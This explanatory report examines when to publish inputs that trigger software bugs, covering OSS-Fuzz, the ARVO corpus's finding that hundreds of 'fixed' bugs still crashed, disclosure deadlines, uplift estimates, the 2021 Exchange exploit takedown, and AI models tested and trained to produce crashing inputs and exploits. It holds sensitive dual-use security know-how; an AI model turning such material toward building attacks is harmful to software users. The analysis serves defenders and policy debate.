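# Giving or withholding the inputs that trigger software vulnerabilities: disclosure rules and AI models

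## What a triggering input is, and what it adds for attackers and defenders

A triggering input is a file, message or other piece of data that makes a program show a particular bug, usually by crashing. Sources also call it a proof of concept, a proof of vulnerability, a reproducer or a test case. The bugs discussed here are mostly memory-safety bugs, errors that let a program read or write memory it should not. They are common in the languages C and C++, which leave much of the work of managing memory to the programmer. An attacker who can control such an error may be able to take over the machine. An exploit is an input or program that achieves this or some other real gain for the attacker.

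Thousands of triggering inputs are public. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 6,138 vulnerabilities in 311 open-source projects, stored with the software versions and inputs needed to reproduce them. Researchers test AI systems on such collections, and some developers train models on them. Defenders use the inputs to repair software, but attackers can also build attacks from them, so anyone who holds a triggering input has to decide whether to publish it now, publish it later, show it to a few people or keep it private.

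### The life of a bug

Picta is a C library, invented for this example, that reads picture files. A phone app, a web server and a shop's photo kiosk all contain copies of it. Each file contains the picture's width near the beginning, and for one rarely used format Picta relies on that number without checking it. When the number is wrong, Picta reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it.

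Fuzzing finds the mistake. Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, describes fuzzing as automated testing that gives a program invalid, unexpected or random data to find bugs. Testers usually build the program with a sanitizer, extra checking code that halts it at the first illegal use of memory, because many such errors otherwise go unnoticed. After millions of damaged pictures, Picta crashes. The fuzzer stops and saves the picture that caused the crash, which is the triggering input. The fuzzer that comes with LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, does this by default.

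Since 2016, Google has run fuzzers for open-source projects through OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests more than 1,000 projects and had helped to fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities by August 2025. OSS-Fuzz attaches the triggering input to every report, and Google, in *Reproducing OSS-Fuzz issues*, asks maintainers to reproduce a bug reliably before they try to fix it. Picta's maintainer runs the file, traces the crash to the unchecked number, adds a check, and runs the same file again to confirm that Picta rejects it. According to Google's *Fixing a bug*, Google's servers then run the saved input against the newest build once a day and mark the bug as fixed only when the crash stops. When Picta 2.4 comes out, the app's developers install it within the week, and the kiosk's owner installs it much later.

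The input matters most when the maintainer reproduces the bug and tests the fix. An older study cited by Mei and colleagues gives some idea of how much work reproduction takes without one. Researchers spent over 3,600 hours on publicly reported vulnerabilities and reproduced 368, or nearly ten hours for each success. Users don't need the input to update, since they can install Picta 2.4 without knowing what was wrong with 2.3. But a company that ships its own altered copy of the library may want the input to check whether its copy has the bug and whether the fix works there too.

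When a test no longer crashes, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the bug is fixed. Mei and colleagues point out that a change in the test program or the compiler settings can stop an input from reaching a bug that is still there. Several inputs that reach the same bug by different routes make a stronger test, so Mei and colleagues keep such duplicates in ARVO.

Turning Picta's crash file into an exploit takes more work. Loading the file into the kiosk only stops the picture viewer, though a crash on a web server could cause an outage. To run their own code, attackers have to turn a small memory error into control of the program and get past a modern system's defences. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to build an exploit from a triggering input, describes a vulnerability as "not yet an attack". *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*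 (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) used private data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, and found that the median exploit took 22 days to develop once someone had found the vulnerability. AI agents can be far quicker. Those in ExploitGym had two hours per case, but in May 2026 the best of them succeeded in fewer than one case in five, with standard defences switched off.

Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, makes the same point about the proofs of concept it publishes. It says that almost none can be used as an attack without substantial further work, since each typically covers only one link in an exploit chain. The team is defending its own practice, but the ExploitGym results suggest that it is right about the further work needed, although an attacker with a strong model has less of it to do.

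### Zero-days, n-days and live vulnerabilities

A zero-day is a vulnerability with no available fix; the name refers to the number of days the vendor has known about it. Some analysts use the word more narrowly. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts only vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a patch was public, and reports 90 for 2025. The broader meaning suits triggering inputs better, because an unfixed bug leaves users exposed even if no one has attacked them yet.

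An n-day is a public vulnerability that has a fix, which many users may not have installed. The patch gap is the time between the fix becoming visible and users installing it. A live vulnerability is one that still works against the newest version of the software. Most live vulnerabilities are zero-days. The separate term is useful because it also covers bugs that a database lists as fixed but that still crash the newest version.

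Picta's bug was a zero-day until version 2.4 fixed it and an n-day from then on, but the crash file stayed the same. Picta 2.4 rejects the file, so a researcher with that version can open it safely. The kiosk still runs version 2.1 and crashes as before. The danger therefore depends on which version of Picta reads the file, and old versions can stay in use for years.

Attackers make heavy use of vulnerabilities that already have patches. Ablon and Bogart note that zero-days are useful against targets that install patches diligently, while older vulnerabilities are enough for the rest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Time to Exploit Plummets as N-Day Flaws Dominate*, the security company Flashpoint found that n-days make up over 80% of its list of exploited vulnerabilities, and that the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 days in 2025. Flashpoint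 sells this kind of intelligence, but Charrier and colleagues also see the interval shrinking. Keeping the input secret after a fix gives limited protection, because attackers study patches to work out what they repair. Google Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to publishing the vulnerability.

### Forms of disclosure

Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including the triggering input, and gives the vendor a day's warning at most. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the classic argument for it in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (2007). He says secrecy helps users only if attackers cannot find the bug themselves and vendors spend money fixing bugs that nobody knows about, and he thinks both assumptions are false. In his view, a vulnerability hurts customers more than the company, so the company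 treats it as a public-relations problem, and publication makes that problem acute. Microsoft's Scott Culp disagreed. According to Schneier's *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001), Culp called the practice "information anarchy" and wanted researchers to stop arming hackers. Part of this dispute is empirical, and researchers have since tried to measure how much published exploits add to attacks.

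Coordinated disclosure means telling the maintainer first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. CERT/CC, an American organisation that mediates between finders and vendors, prefers it. In *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, CERT/CC argues that users deserve to know about flaws in their products, but that publishing quickly without a remedy exposes them to attack. The finder and vendor typically publish a limited account on the agreed day. CERT/CC explains that they may withhold details such as the triggering input to slow exploit development until users have the fix.

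Much of the pressure on vendors to fix vulnerabilities comes from the disclosure deadline. Before adopting one, Project Zero's researchers had let vendors set the date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months. Under Project Zero's 90-day deadline, 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities had become public without a patch by July 2025. Ninety days is now the usual deadline, according to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), and OSS-Fuzz uses it too. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days, whether or not there is a patch. The model policy of OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, shortens 90 days to seven when attackers are already exploiting the bug. Schneier thinks coordinated disclosure is a good idea as long as full disclosure remains the threat behind it, and Project Zero's experience with and without deadlines fits that view rather well.

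An embargo is an agreed period in which those who know of a vulnerability keep it secret. It matters most when several vendors have to repair the same flaw. If one of Picta's users patches early and in public, attackers can read the patch and go after everyone else, so the vendors agree to release together. Google Project Zero waited 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws. An embargo is riskier when rediscovery is more likely, meaning that a second party independently finds what someone else already knows. In Ablon and Bogart's data, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days after one year. At that rate a three-month embargo would carry little risk, but the figure describes one private collection from before AI models searched for bugs, and the rate today may well be higher. Project Zero also complains that sharing under embargo leads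 to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules on who is included.

Restricted sharing gives the details to a chosen group and withholds them from the public, sometimes permanently. The argument for it is that selected defenders can test their systems and prepare while attackers know nothing. This argument weakens as the group grows, because each new member could leak the details. CERT/CC accepts that public disclosure may be unnecessary when a product has few users and the vendor reaches all of them. For widely deployed or open-source software, CERT/CC considers private notice to all users often impractical. The kiosk's owner, for example, may not know that the kiosk contains Picta.

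### Uplift

All four practices rest on a guess about how much the information helps each side. The usual word for that help is uplift. For a given actor, budget and time limit, and a given goal,

uplift = probability of success with the resource − probability of success without it.

Uplift can be good or bad, depending on who gets it. The baseline being subtracted must include everything the actor could have used anyway. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) require this for AI models and want the comparison group to have search engines and ordinary software. They divide by the baseline instead of subtracting it, as does *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). A ratio is easy to compare across tasks but doesn't show the size of the change. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 10% to 50% are both fivefold, but the second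 adds ten times as many successes. If the baseline is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues interpret as the sign of a new capability.

The numbers in this Picta example are invented. The maintainer has one working day to produce a tested fix. Starting from a vague complaint about a crash, the maintainer needs about ten hours to build a file that shows the bug and another three to fix it. With the triggering input, the maintainer needs only the three hours. The attacker, who is moderately skilled and works alone, wants to run code on the kiosk before its owner updates it in 14 days. Picta 2.4 and its source code are public. The attacker needs about four days to work back from the patch to a crash and about twelve more to turn the crash into an exploit. With the input, the attacker needs only the twelve days.

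| Actor and goal | Time limit | Success without the input | Success with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer, tested fix | 1 day | 20% | 90% | 70 points |
| Attacker, code running on the kiosk | 14 days | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Same attacker, kiosk updated later | 60 days | 70% | 72% | 2 points |

The 70 points and the 30 points measure different things, so subtracting one from the other requires deciding what a day's delay and a hijacked kiosk are each worth. The file's value to the attacker also depends on time, since the last row shows that an attacker given two months succeeds with or without it. The maintainer gets the full benefit from a private copy sent before the fix, while the attacker gains only if the file becomes public when old copies of the software are still in use. This is the case for delaying publication, but delay hurts other defenders who could have used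 the file in the meantime, such as the company with its own altered copy of Picta.

The choice of actor matters as much. Google Project Zero argues that anyone able to turn its reports into a reliable attack could usually have built a similar one from other bugs, which implies little uplift for experts. A complete novice cannot build an attack even with the triggering input. Most of the uplift would then go to people in between, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's safety threshold that refers to a "moderately skilled actor". AI models change this in two ways. Novices can make use of a triggering input if a model can write the exploit for them. A published input also becomes less valuable to everybody if a model can rebuild it from a description. Wang and colleagues have already had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 produce a triggering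 input where a public bug had none.

### Testing and training, on fixed bugs and on live ones

Discussions of AI and triggering inputs often run together four activities that carry different risks.

Models are most commonly tested on bugs that have already been fixed. In CyberGym, a widely used benchmark, the model receives a program's source code and a description of a bug, and has to produce an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one (*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, 2026). The test produces a score and an input that triggers an old bug, so the input threatens only users who have not updated.

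When researchers test a model on vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed, they have no patched version to compare against, and every success creates a triggering input. They then face the same choices about disclosure as anyone else who finds a vulnerability.

Training a model on fixed bugs teaches it to make triggering inputs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, reports using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts, on tens of thousands of bugs from OSS-Fuzz. The model earned its reward when its input triggered the particular bug described to it. Each of those inputs may be worthless against current software, but the skill of making them carries over, at least in part, to bugs that no one has reported, and software updates don't remove it. Defenders can use the same skill, so who benefits depends on who has the model.

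Training a model on unfixed vulnerabilities adds another risk. The model might retain the details and repeat them to a stranger, which could break an embargo even if nobody shared a file.

Public corpora are meant to contain only bugs that maintainers have fixed, but inputs that trigger unfixed bugs can become public in two ways. First, maintainers can miss a disclosure deadline. Google (2022), for example, warned an open-source project that a bug report would become public automatically after 90 days without a patch. Second, an automatic check can record a fix that never happened. Mei and colleagues reported hundreds of such cases to OSS-Fuzz. A developer who downloads a corpus of "fixed" bugs may therefore unintentionally test or train on zero-days.

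## OSS-Fuzz and ARVO: a public corpus that also contained unfixed bugs

Google's OSS-Fuzz keeps each bug report private at first, then automatically publishes it with the triggering input attached. This gives defenders a very large supply of real bugs. But OSS-Fuzz relies on an automatic check to determine which bugs are fixed, and Mei and colleagues, who built the ARVO collection from these reports, found that the check was wrong in hundreds of cases.

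### When a report becomes public

While a report is private, only the people the project has named as its contacts, usually its maintainers, can download the input. They have to log in with a Google account, according to Google's documentation.

Under OSS-Fuzz's *Bug Disclosure Guidelines*, a bug report becomes public 90 days after OSS-Fuzz notifies the project or after the fix is released, whichever comes first. A project can get a 14-day grace period if it says before the deadline that it will release a patch on a specific day within that period. The report then stays private until the patch is available. Google's general disclosure policy has the same deadline and grace period, but it also allows publication after seven days when attackers are already exploiting an unpatched bug. The OSS-Fuzz guidelines don't mention this seven-day rule.

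An earlier introduction to OSS-Fuzz gives a different rule, under which a bug report becomes public 30 days after the service verifies the fix or 90 days after the bug is reported, whichever is earlier. Suppose the maintainer of Picta, the invented picture library, fixes a bug on day 20. Under the old rule, the input would become public on day 50, giving users a month to update. Under the current rule, it becomes public at about day 20. If the bug isn't fixed, the report becomes public on day 90 under both rules, though the grace period can extend this to day 104.

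The current wording was in use by May 2021. That month, adamjonas (2021), in *doc*, proposed a note about OSS-Fuzz for Bitcoin Core, the main software of the Bitcoin network, and another contributor quoted the wording in the discussion. A copy of OSS-Fuzz's guidelines from December 2025 has the same text.

In practice, OSS-Fuzz can make a report public before a fix is "released" in the sense of a new version that users can install. As Mei and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper, in August 2024, reports open automatically once OSS-Fuzz detects a fix in the project's newest source code. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, tells its packagers that a public OSS-Fuzz report means the project has fixed the bug in its source repository, and that they should check whether a release has followed. If a project takes a week to prepare a release, the input may therefore become public before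 users can install the fix.

There is a reasonable case for opening reports this early. Anyone who watches the source code can see the patch, and an attacker who cares about one project can fuzz it harder than Google does, so the most determined attackers may already have the bug. An attacker who has the input also still has to find a route to the same code inside a finished application, because OSS-Fuzz feeds the input to a library through a small test program. Publication tells the library's users that they need to update, and many of them may not find out any other way. Only 221 of ARVO's 6,138 vulnerabilities are linked to a CVE identifier, the standard public number that security bulletins and scanning tools use for a vulnerability.

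The 90-day disclosure deadline suits some projects badly. Computers on the Bitcoin network update at different times, and problems on those that haven't updated can affect those that have. One Bitcoin Core developer surveyed the bugs first found by fuzzing and judged that none would have justified a longer deadline. The project still reserved the right to hide a serious bug for more than 90 days, and adamjonas warns readers of this in a note.

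### How ARVO rebuilds old bugs

A triggering input from 2018 is of little use without the 2018 version of the program it crashed. Rebuilding that version is difficult because open-source software depends on other projects' code, which keeps changing. The image program ImageMagick, for example, relies on 15 separate components. Google's reproduction tool restores the old version of the main project but uses the current versions of the other components, which are often incompatible with it.

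ARVO starts from reports that OSS-Fuzz has marked as security bugs with a verified fix. For each one, it finds the commands in the build instructions that download source code and changes them to fetch every component in the version from the time of the report. It leaves the rest of the build alone. Some download addresses no longer work, and a person has to replace any that the program needs. This manual work is limited, because only 53 missing resources have turned up in eight years of reports and many bugs share the same ones.

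ARVO then runs the input on two versions of the program. It keeps the bug only if the old version crashes and the version recorded as fixed runs normally. To find the change that fixed the bug, ARVO tests a version halfway between the two, keeps the half of the history in which the crash stops, and repeats until one change is left. OSS-Fuzz records only a range of changes, because it checks for fixes about once a day. In one ImageMagick case, the range contained 14 changes affecting 83 files, and the version that OSS-Fuzz gave as the fix had only updated a change log.

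Each finished entry comes with the triggering input, the fix and two container images, one of the vulnerable version and one of the fixed version. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run. A researcher can reproduce the crash with a single command, or change the source code and recompile it. There are 12,276 of these images. The latest rebuild of the whole collection took about four weeks on a server with 192 processor cores.

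To compare ARVO with Google's tool, Mei and colleagues drew 100 OSS-Fuzz bugs at random and tried to reproduce each of them with both.

| Components in the project | Reproduced by Google's tool | Reproduced by ARVO |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27 of 47 | 41 of 47 |
| Two to four | 10 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
| Five to ten | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| More than ten | 0 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| All | 37 of 100 | 81 of 100 |

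Google's tool failed on every project with five or more components, so a corpus built with it would consist mostly of simple software. ARVO's score fell from 81 to 46 when Mei and colleagues switched off its control of the other components' versions. The success rate for the full collection is lower than for the sample, at 69% (6,138 of 8,921), mainly because some projects take hours to compile and the work was unfinished. The method also seems to work on other software. A prototype reproduced 78 of 100 crash reports for the Linux kernel, after the researchers excluded 44 reports whose source code they could no longer access.

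### What defenders gain

A stored input makes it easy to test a proposed fix. In 2024, Mei and colleagues gave two OpenAI models the faulty function and the crash report for each of 100 bugs, had them rewrite the function, compiled the result and ran the triggering input again. GPT-4 stopped the crash in 20 cases and GPT-3.5 in 13. Those scores are long out of date, but the method is still useful because a computer can repeat the test for thousands of patches. However, one of GPT-3.5's repairs prevented the crash but broke the program's normal behaviour, which rerunning the input alone could not reveal.

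ARVO also helps people who need to find the fix for a bug. For example, a company that ships its own modified copy of a library may want to apply the fix without taking a whole new version. Google publishes a list of fixes for OSS-Fuzz bugs, and Mei and colleagues compared it with ARVO on the 2,219 vulnerabilities that appear in both. After checking samples by hand, they estimated that ARVO identified the right fix in 89.4% of cases and Google's list in 82.9%. Where the two disagreed, ARVO was correct about twice as often. The typical fix is small, with a median of six lines added and two removed.

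Several teams used ARVO to measure their systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The AI benchmark CyberGym also takes some of its bugs from ARVO. ARVO can put old bugs back into a single version of a program, so that researchers can count how many of them a fuzzer finds. It did this for 45 of the 177 historical bugs in Ghostscript, a program that renders documents. It most often failed because a shallower bug crashed the program before the input could reach the intended one.

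Many projects keep crashing inputs as regression tests, which catch an old bug if someone reintroduces it. Samba's *Oss-fuzz reproduction steps*, for example, explains how to convert some crashes into a form that fits easily into the project's test suite. The tests that ship with a fix can therefore make an input public while it is still private in the bug tracker.

### Bugs marked as fixed that still crashed

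In nearly half of the cases where ARVO failed to reproduce a bug, the software compiled but did not behave as expected when it read the input. Either the vulnerable version did not crash, or the supposedly fixed version did.

Mei and colleagues then tested whether the error lay in ARVO's rebuilding process or in the OSS-Fuzz records. Google archives the compiled programs on which OSS-Fuzz runs its checks. The researchers took 1,000 cases in which they had been unable to confirm the fix, downloaded the programs that OSS-Fuzz had used to verify it, and ran the recorded inputs. In 572 cases the program still crashed. ARVO's rebuilding process could not have caused these crashes, because the test did not use it. The researchers looked for other causes, such as errors in version control, and concluded that the OSS-Fuzz records were wrong.

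The errors varied in seriousness. Some reports described crashes that nobody could trigger consistently, for instance because they depended on the exact timing of two operations. These reports clutter the data but are of little use to an attacker. In other cases the maintainers had fixed the bug, but later than OSS-Fuzz recorded. The most serious errors involved bugs that still crashed the newest version of the software, and Mei and colleagues reported more than 300 of these to OSS-Fuzz.

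A late fix can also do harm, because the input that triggers the bug may be public before the fix arrives. For example, OSS-Fuzz marked a memory error in an image-reading library as fixed and pointed to a change that had only edited the project's README, a text file that introduces the software. The actual repair, which corrected the amount of memory that the program copied, came nearly two years later, in April 2022. All that time, anyone could find the triggering input in the public report. A different fuzzing engine had produced a second, almost identical report, and the same repair resolved both. The maintainers may have learned from that second report that the bug was still there, since OSS-Fuzz rediscovered many of the wrongly closed bugs and reported them again.

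When the check finds that a crash has stopped, OSS-Fuzz automatically messages the project. The LLVM project received one such message stating that the test case "is verified as fixed" and asking the recipient to file a bug if this is incorrect (OSS-Fuzz, 2024). A busy maintainer has little reason to doubt such a message, which helps explain why maintainers missed the errors. Mei and colleagues suspect that some developers stopped investigating because of these messages, and that later changes to the code then kept the input from reaching the bug without removing it. The bug is then harder to find, because the input that used to reveal it no longer works.

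Others relied on the same check. Packagers who follow Gentoo's advice will take a public report as evidence that the project has fixed the bug. Karimi (2021) asked in *validitiy of reporting bugs* how many OSS-Fuzz vulnerabilities anyone had confirmed as real, and Google's Oliver Chang answered that all of them were "verified to be consistently reproducible". Mei and colleagues could not trigger some of the crashes, which contradicts his answer.

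The argument for early publication assumes that a fix exists, so that users at risk can protect themselves by updating. If a bug is wrongly marked as fixed, publishing the input that triggers it exposes everyone who uses the software, even people who install every update the day it appears, and they have no way of knowing. Mei and colleagues report no attack that used one of these inputs, so the size of the harm is unknown.

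### How often "fixed" is wrong

The collection began with 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records. With at least 300 bugs that still crashed the newest version, the rate is

300 ÷ 10,440 ≈ 2.9%.

That sounds low, but it matters for anyone who publishes a large corpus under the rule "fixed bugs only" and takes the label on trust. At this rate, a corpus of 10,000 entries would contain about 290 live bugs, each with an input that triggers it. Even a small corpus would probably contain some. If errors were spread evenly, the chance that 100 randomly chosen entries include at least one live bug would be

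1 − 0.971¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

In reality the errors may cluster in certain projects, which would make some small collections safer and others worse.

The 2.9% could be too high or too low. Some of the crashes may come from the small test program that OSS-Fuzz uses and not from the library itself, so Mei and colleagues call the bugs "potentially unfixed" in their ethics statement. But the figure leaves out bugs that remain in the code and are no longer triggered by their original input because of a later change. It also leaves out bugs that were fixed after a year or two, which a corpus released in the meantime would have included. OSS-Fuzz does run a daily test. The National Vulnerability Database, the US government's main catalogue of vulnerabilities, records reported patches without testing them, so there is little reason to expect its labels to be more reliable.

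The paper gives three totals for false records. The introduction gives 1,518 records with incorrect data about the crash or the fix, which is 14.5% of the 10,440. A later section gives 1,519 false positives, which matches the 8,921 records left after the researchers removed them. These two figures evidently describe the same group, with one of them off by one. The ethics statement gives 2,381 "potential" false positives reported to OSS-Fuzz. The paper doesn't explain this larger number, but it probably counts suspicious records before the researchers confirmed them against Google's archived programs. The 300 or so live bugs make up about a fifth of the 1,519 false positives.

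ARVO is safer than the tracker it draws from because it leaves out any bug whose "fixed" version still crashes. CyberGym and other benchmarks that take bugs from ARVO benefit from this filter, but a developer who gathers training data straight from the tracker does not. The filter can still miss unfixed bugs. Mei and colleagues attribute most of the roughly 10% of fixes that ARVO gets wrong to changes that stopped the crash without repairing the bug, and a slightly different input may still trigger some of those bugs. Whoever releases a corpus of fixed bugs therefore has to confirm the fixes independently, hold back and report the entries that fail, and accept that a few unfixed bugs will probably remain.

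### Did the researchers find new vulnerabilities?

In their ethics statement, Mei and colleagues point out that they used only public data from the OSS-Fuzz tracker and conclude that "we have not found any new vulnerabilities". This is correct in a narrow sense, because Google's fuzzers had found every bug and OSS-Fuzz had told every project about them. The researchers did not create the inputs or make them public.

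That conclusion doesn't follow from the public data, though, because the researchers found that hundreds of bugs listed as closed were still open. An attacker who read one of those reports would have seen that the bug was marked as fixed and might well have moved on. Knowing which reports are wrong makes the inputs much more useful, even if every input was already public. The public inputs are therefore part of the baseline for measuring uplift, and a list of the ones that still work would add to it. The list would add little for an attacker with the time and computers to do the same research, and more for everyone else.

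The researchers' own descriptions support this. In 2024, Mei and colleagues called the cases zero-day vulnerabilities, which fits the usual meaning of the term because no fix was available. They warned that attackers could use the accompanying inputs to develop exploits. The 2026 version drops the term "zero-day" but still describes the open bugs as a serious risk. The researchers also handled the bugs as people normally handle new vulnerabilities. They reported them privately, and the case they describe in detail is one that its maintainers had already fixed. This was sensible, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that they had found nothing new.

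Both versions of the paper, written 22 months apart, state that further disclosure of the existing bugs "is being processed". The sentence may have been carried over from the earlier version. If it was still accurate in June 2026, the process had lasted more than seven times as long as the 90 days that OSS-Fuzz allows a project. A disclosure deadline works through the threat of publication, which had no force here because the reports and their inputs were already public.

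### What Google changed

Google has added part of ARVO, the code that rebuilds old bugs, to OSS-Fuzz. In May 2025, n132 (2025) submitted the code for review in *ARVO reproducer for OSS-Fuzz Merging*, and Google's Oliver Chang asked for changes to make it easier to read and maintain. Chang added it in October 2025, in a directory for experimental contributions. The code makes it easier to check whether an old bug is really fixed, but it doesn't change the daily check that closes new reports.

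Correcting the false records took longer. Mei and colleagues still listed it as future work in June 2026, almost two years after they first described the problem. They also still planned to add the component that locates fixes to OSS-Fuzz.

According to Google's *From finding to fixing*, OSS-Fuzz now also attaches patches written by CodeMender, an AI system, to eligible reports of memory-safety bugs in C and C++ projects, unless a project opts out. Faster patches would shorten the time a bug stays unfixed. They could also produce more false fixes, because a patch that merely prevents the crash will pass the daily check, and the report will then become public as usual. The risk depends largely on how carefully Google's reviewers and the maintainers examine the patches before anyone applies them.

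The release rule was the same in December 2025 as in 2021, so a report could still become public early if a bug was wrongly judged fixed. In November 2026, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero, a different Google team, would now publish its reports after a fixed number of days, whether or not the bugs had been fixed.

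## GitHub and the Exchange exploit of 2021: does publishing attack code help attackers?

The inputs in OSS-Fuzz reports crash a small test program, and an attacker needs to do much more work to break into anything with them. In March 2021 a researcher posted code on GitHub for exploiting Microsoft Exchange that was much closer to a finished attack, and GitHub removed it within hours.

### The removal

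On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released patches for four zero-days in Exchange Server, which thousands of companies use for email. According to HITB's *Critics fume after Github removes exploit code for Exchange vulnerabilities* (2021), Hafnium, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, began using the flaws in January. Five more groups followed within a few weeks, and the attacks caused as many as 100,000 server infections. By 10 March, Dark Reading was reporting that ten or more advanced groups were exploiting the flaws.

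That day the researcher Nguyen Jang published code on GitHub that combined two of the four flaws into a tool for attacking Exchange servers. GitHub, a widely used code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, removed the tool a few hours later, as VICE's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub* describes.

Accounts differ on how well the tool worked. Dark Reading called it the first fully functional public exploit for these flaws and noted that other researchers had got it working with some adjustments. According to Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021), Jang said it was deliberately made to crash with many errors, to troll the reader. Both accounts can be true, since an expert can quickly fix planted errors that would stop a novice. Such errors offered more protection in 2021 than they would now, because a novice can now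 ask a language model to repair the code.

The Exchange flaws also differed from the bug in Picta, the invented picture library. According to ProxyLogon, a website about the flaws, they were logic errors rather than memory errors, which made an exploit reliable and easy for criminals to reproduce. Public code for such a flaw probably helps an attacker more than a typical crash file does.

GitHub said it removed the code to protect Exchange servers from heavy attacks already under way, according to G5 Cyber Security's *GitHub’s new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks*. Patches had been available for eight days, but many servers still lacked them. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) reported that even after the removal, copies stayed up on other sites, including GitHub's competitor GitLab.

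### What researchers objected to

The security researcher Tavis Ormandy regretted that nobody can share research with professionals without also sharing it with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Other researchers accused GitHub of a double standard, saying it tolerated exploits for other companies' patched products but removed one for Microsoft's. Marcus Hutchins, of the security company Kryptos Logic, disagreed in Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*. He said GitHub had removed malicious code aimed at other companies' products before, and doubted that Microsoft played any part in the decision.

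The security company Tenable made a more practical complaint in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*. It argues that the removal stopped defenders from analysing the code and working out how to detect or block it, while attackers kept breaking into servers. It also says it would be foolish to think the removal put the code out of everyone's reach. The second point weakens the first, because if attackers could get the code from GitLab, so could defenders, and the removal probably made little difference to either.

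### The policy GitHub adopted

In late April 2021, GitHub published a draft policy and invited comments until 1 June. It adopted a revised version on 4 June. GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) lists four main changes:

- GitHub explicitly permits "dual-use" content, meaning material that serves both research and attack, and assumes that people post it with good intentions.
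- It forbids using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, and explains when it may step in to disrupt one.
- Users can appeal against a restriction on their content or account.
- Projects can post contact details so that people can settle complaints with them before reporting them to GitHub.

All four were still in the policy in July 2026. That version allows GitHub to restrict dual-use content in "rare cases of very widespread abuse", when attackers are using the site to deliver the code in an ongoing attack. GitHub then usually puts the content behind a login and removes it only as a last resort. It keeps restrictions temporary where feasible and does not use them to purge every copy of an exploit from the site. Under the policy, npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages, is for installing and running code, not for research.

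This policy probably would not cover the 2021 removal. The policy depends on whether attackers are abusing a particular copy of the code, and the Exchange attackers had been breaking into servers for two months without Jang's code. No account from that week describes an attack that fetched the code from GitHub. But GitHub decides what counts as widespread abuse, so it has some room to act as it did in 2021.

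### What happened to attacks after publication

Researchers were trying to measure the effect of publication well before the Exchange case. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit a vulnerability before it becomes public. They used the antivirus company Symantec's records of program files that consenting customers had downloaded on 11 million computers. Once Symantec had linked a malicious file to a vulnerability, Bilge and Dumitras could find the file's first appearance in the records and check whether it came before the vulnerability was made public.

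They found 18 such vulnerabilities from 2008 to 2011, 11 of which nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, and 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

The main weakness is that Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections after it, so the change of measure may account for part of the jump. The data also can't show what caused the rest. The researchers could date the public release of exploit code for only four of the vulnerabilities, and each release came within a day of disclosure. Attackers therefore got the description and the code at almost the same time, often with a patch to study as well. Disclosure also gives attackers who already have an exploit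 a reason to use it widely before users update.

Disclosure also affects vendors. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used data from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a vulnerability was public. This supports Schneier's argument that publicity makes vendors act. However, the vulnerabilities published early were not chosen at random, and vendors may have fixed them sooner anyway.

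In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) studied how often exploit code becomes public. They checked 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years against two common collections of exploits and found code for 3,164 of them, or about 4%. The median delay before code appeared was two days, but the mean was 91 because a minority came much later. The count excludes code kept elsewhere, and the study did not measure attacks. It shows, however, that public exploits tend to appear when few users have had time to patch.

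The most direct evidence comes from Kenna Security, a company that sold software for deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first and commissioned a research firm, the Cyentia Institute, to analyse its data. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) covered 473 exploited vulnerabilities and reported that attackers gained 47 days when exploit code came out before the patch. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* repeated the comparison and reported a gain of 98 days. It used more data: scans from nearly 500 organisations, attack records from the security company Fortinet and others, and almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna Security tells readers not to dwell on the difference between the two figures, because the measured gain grows with the length of time that researchers observe.

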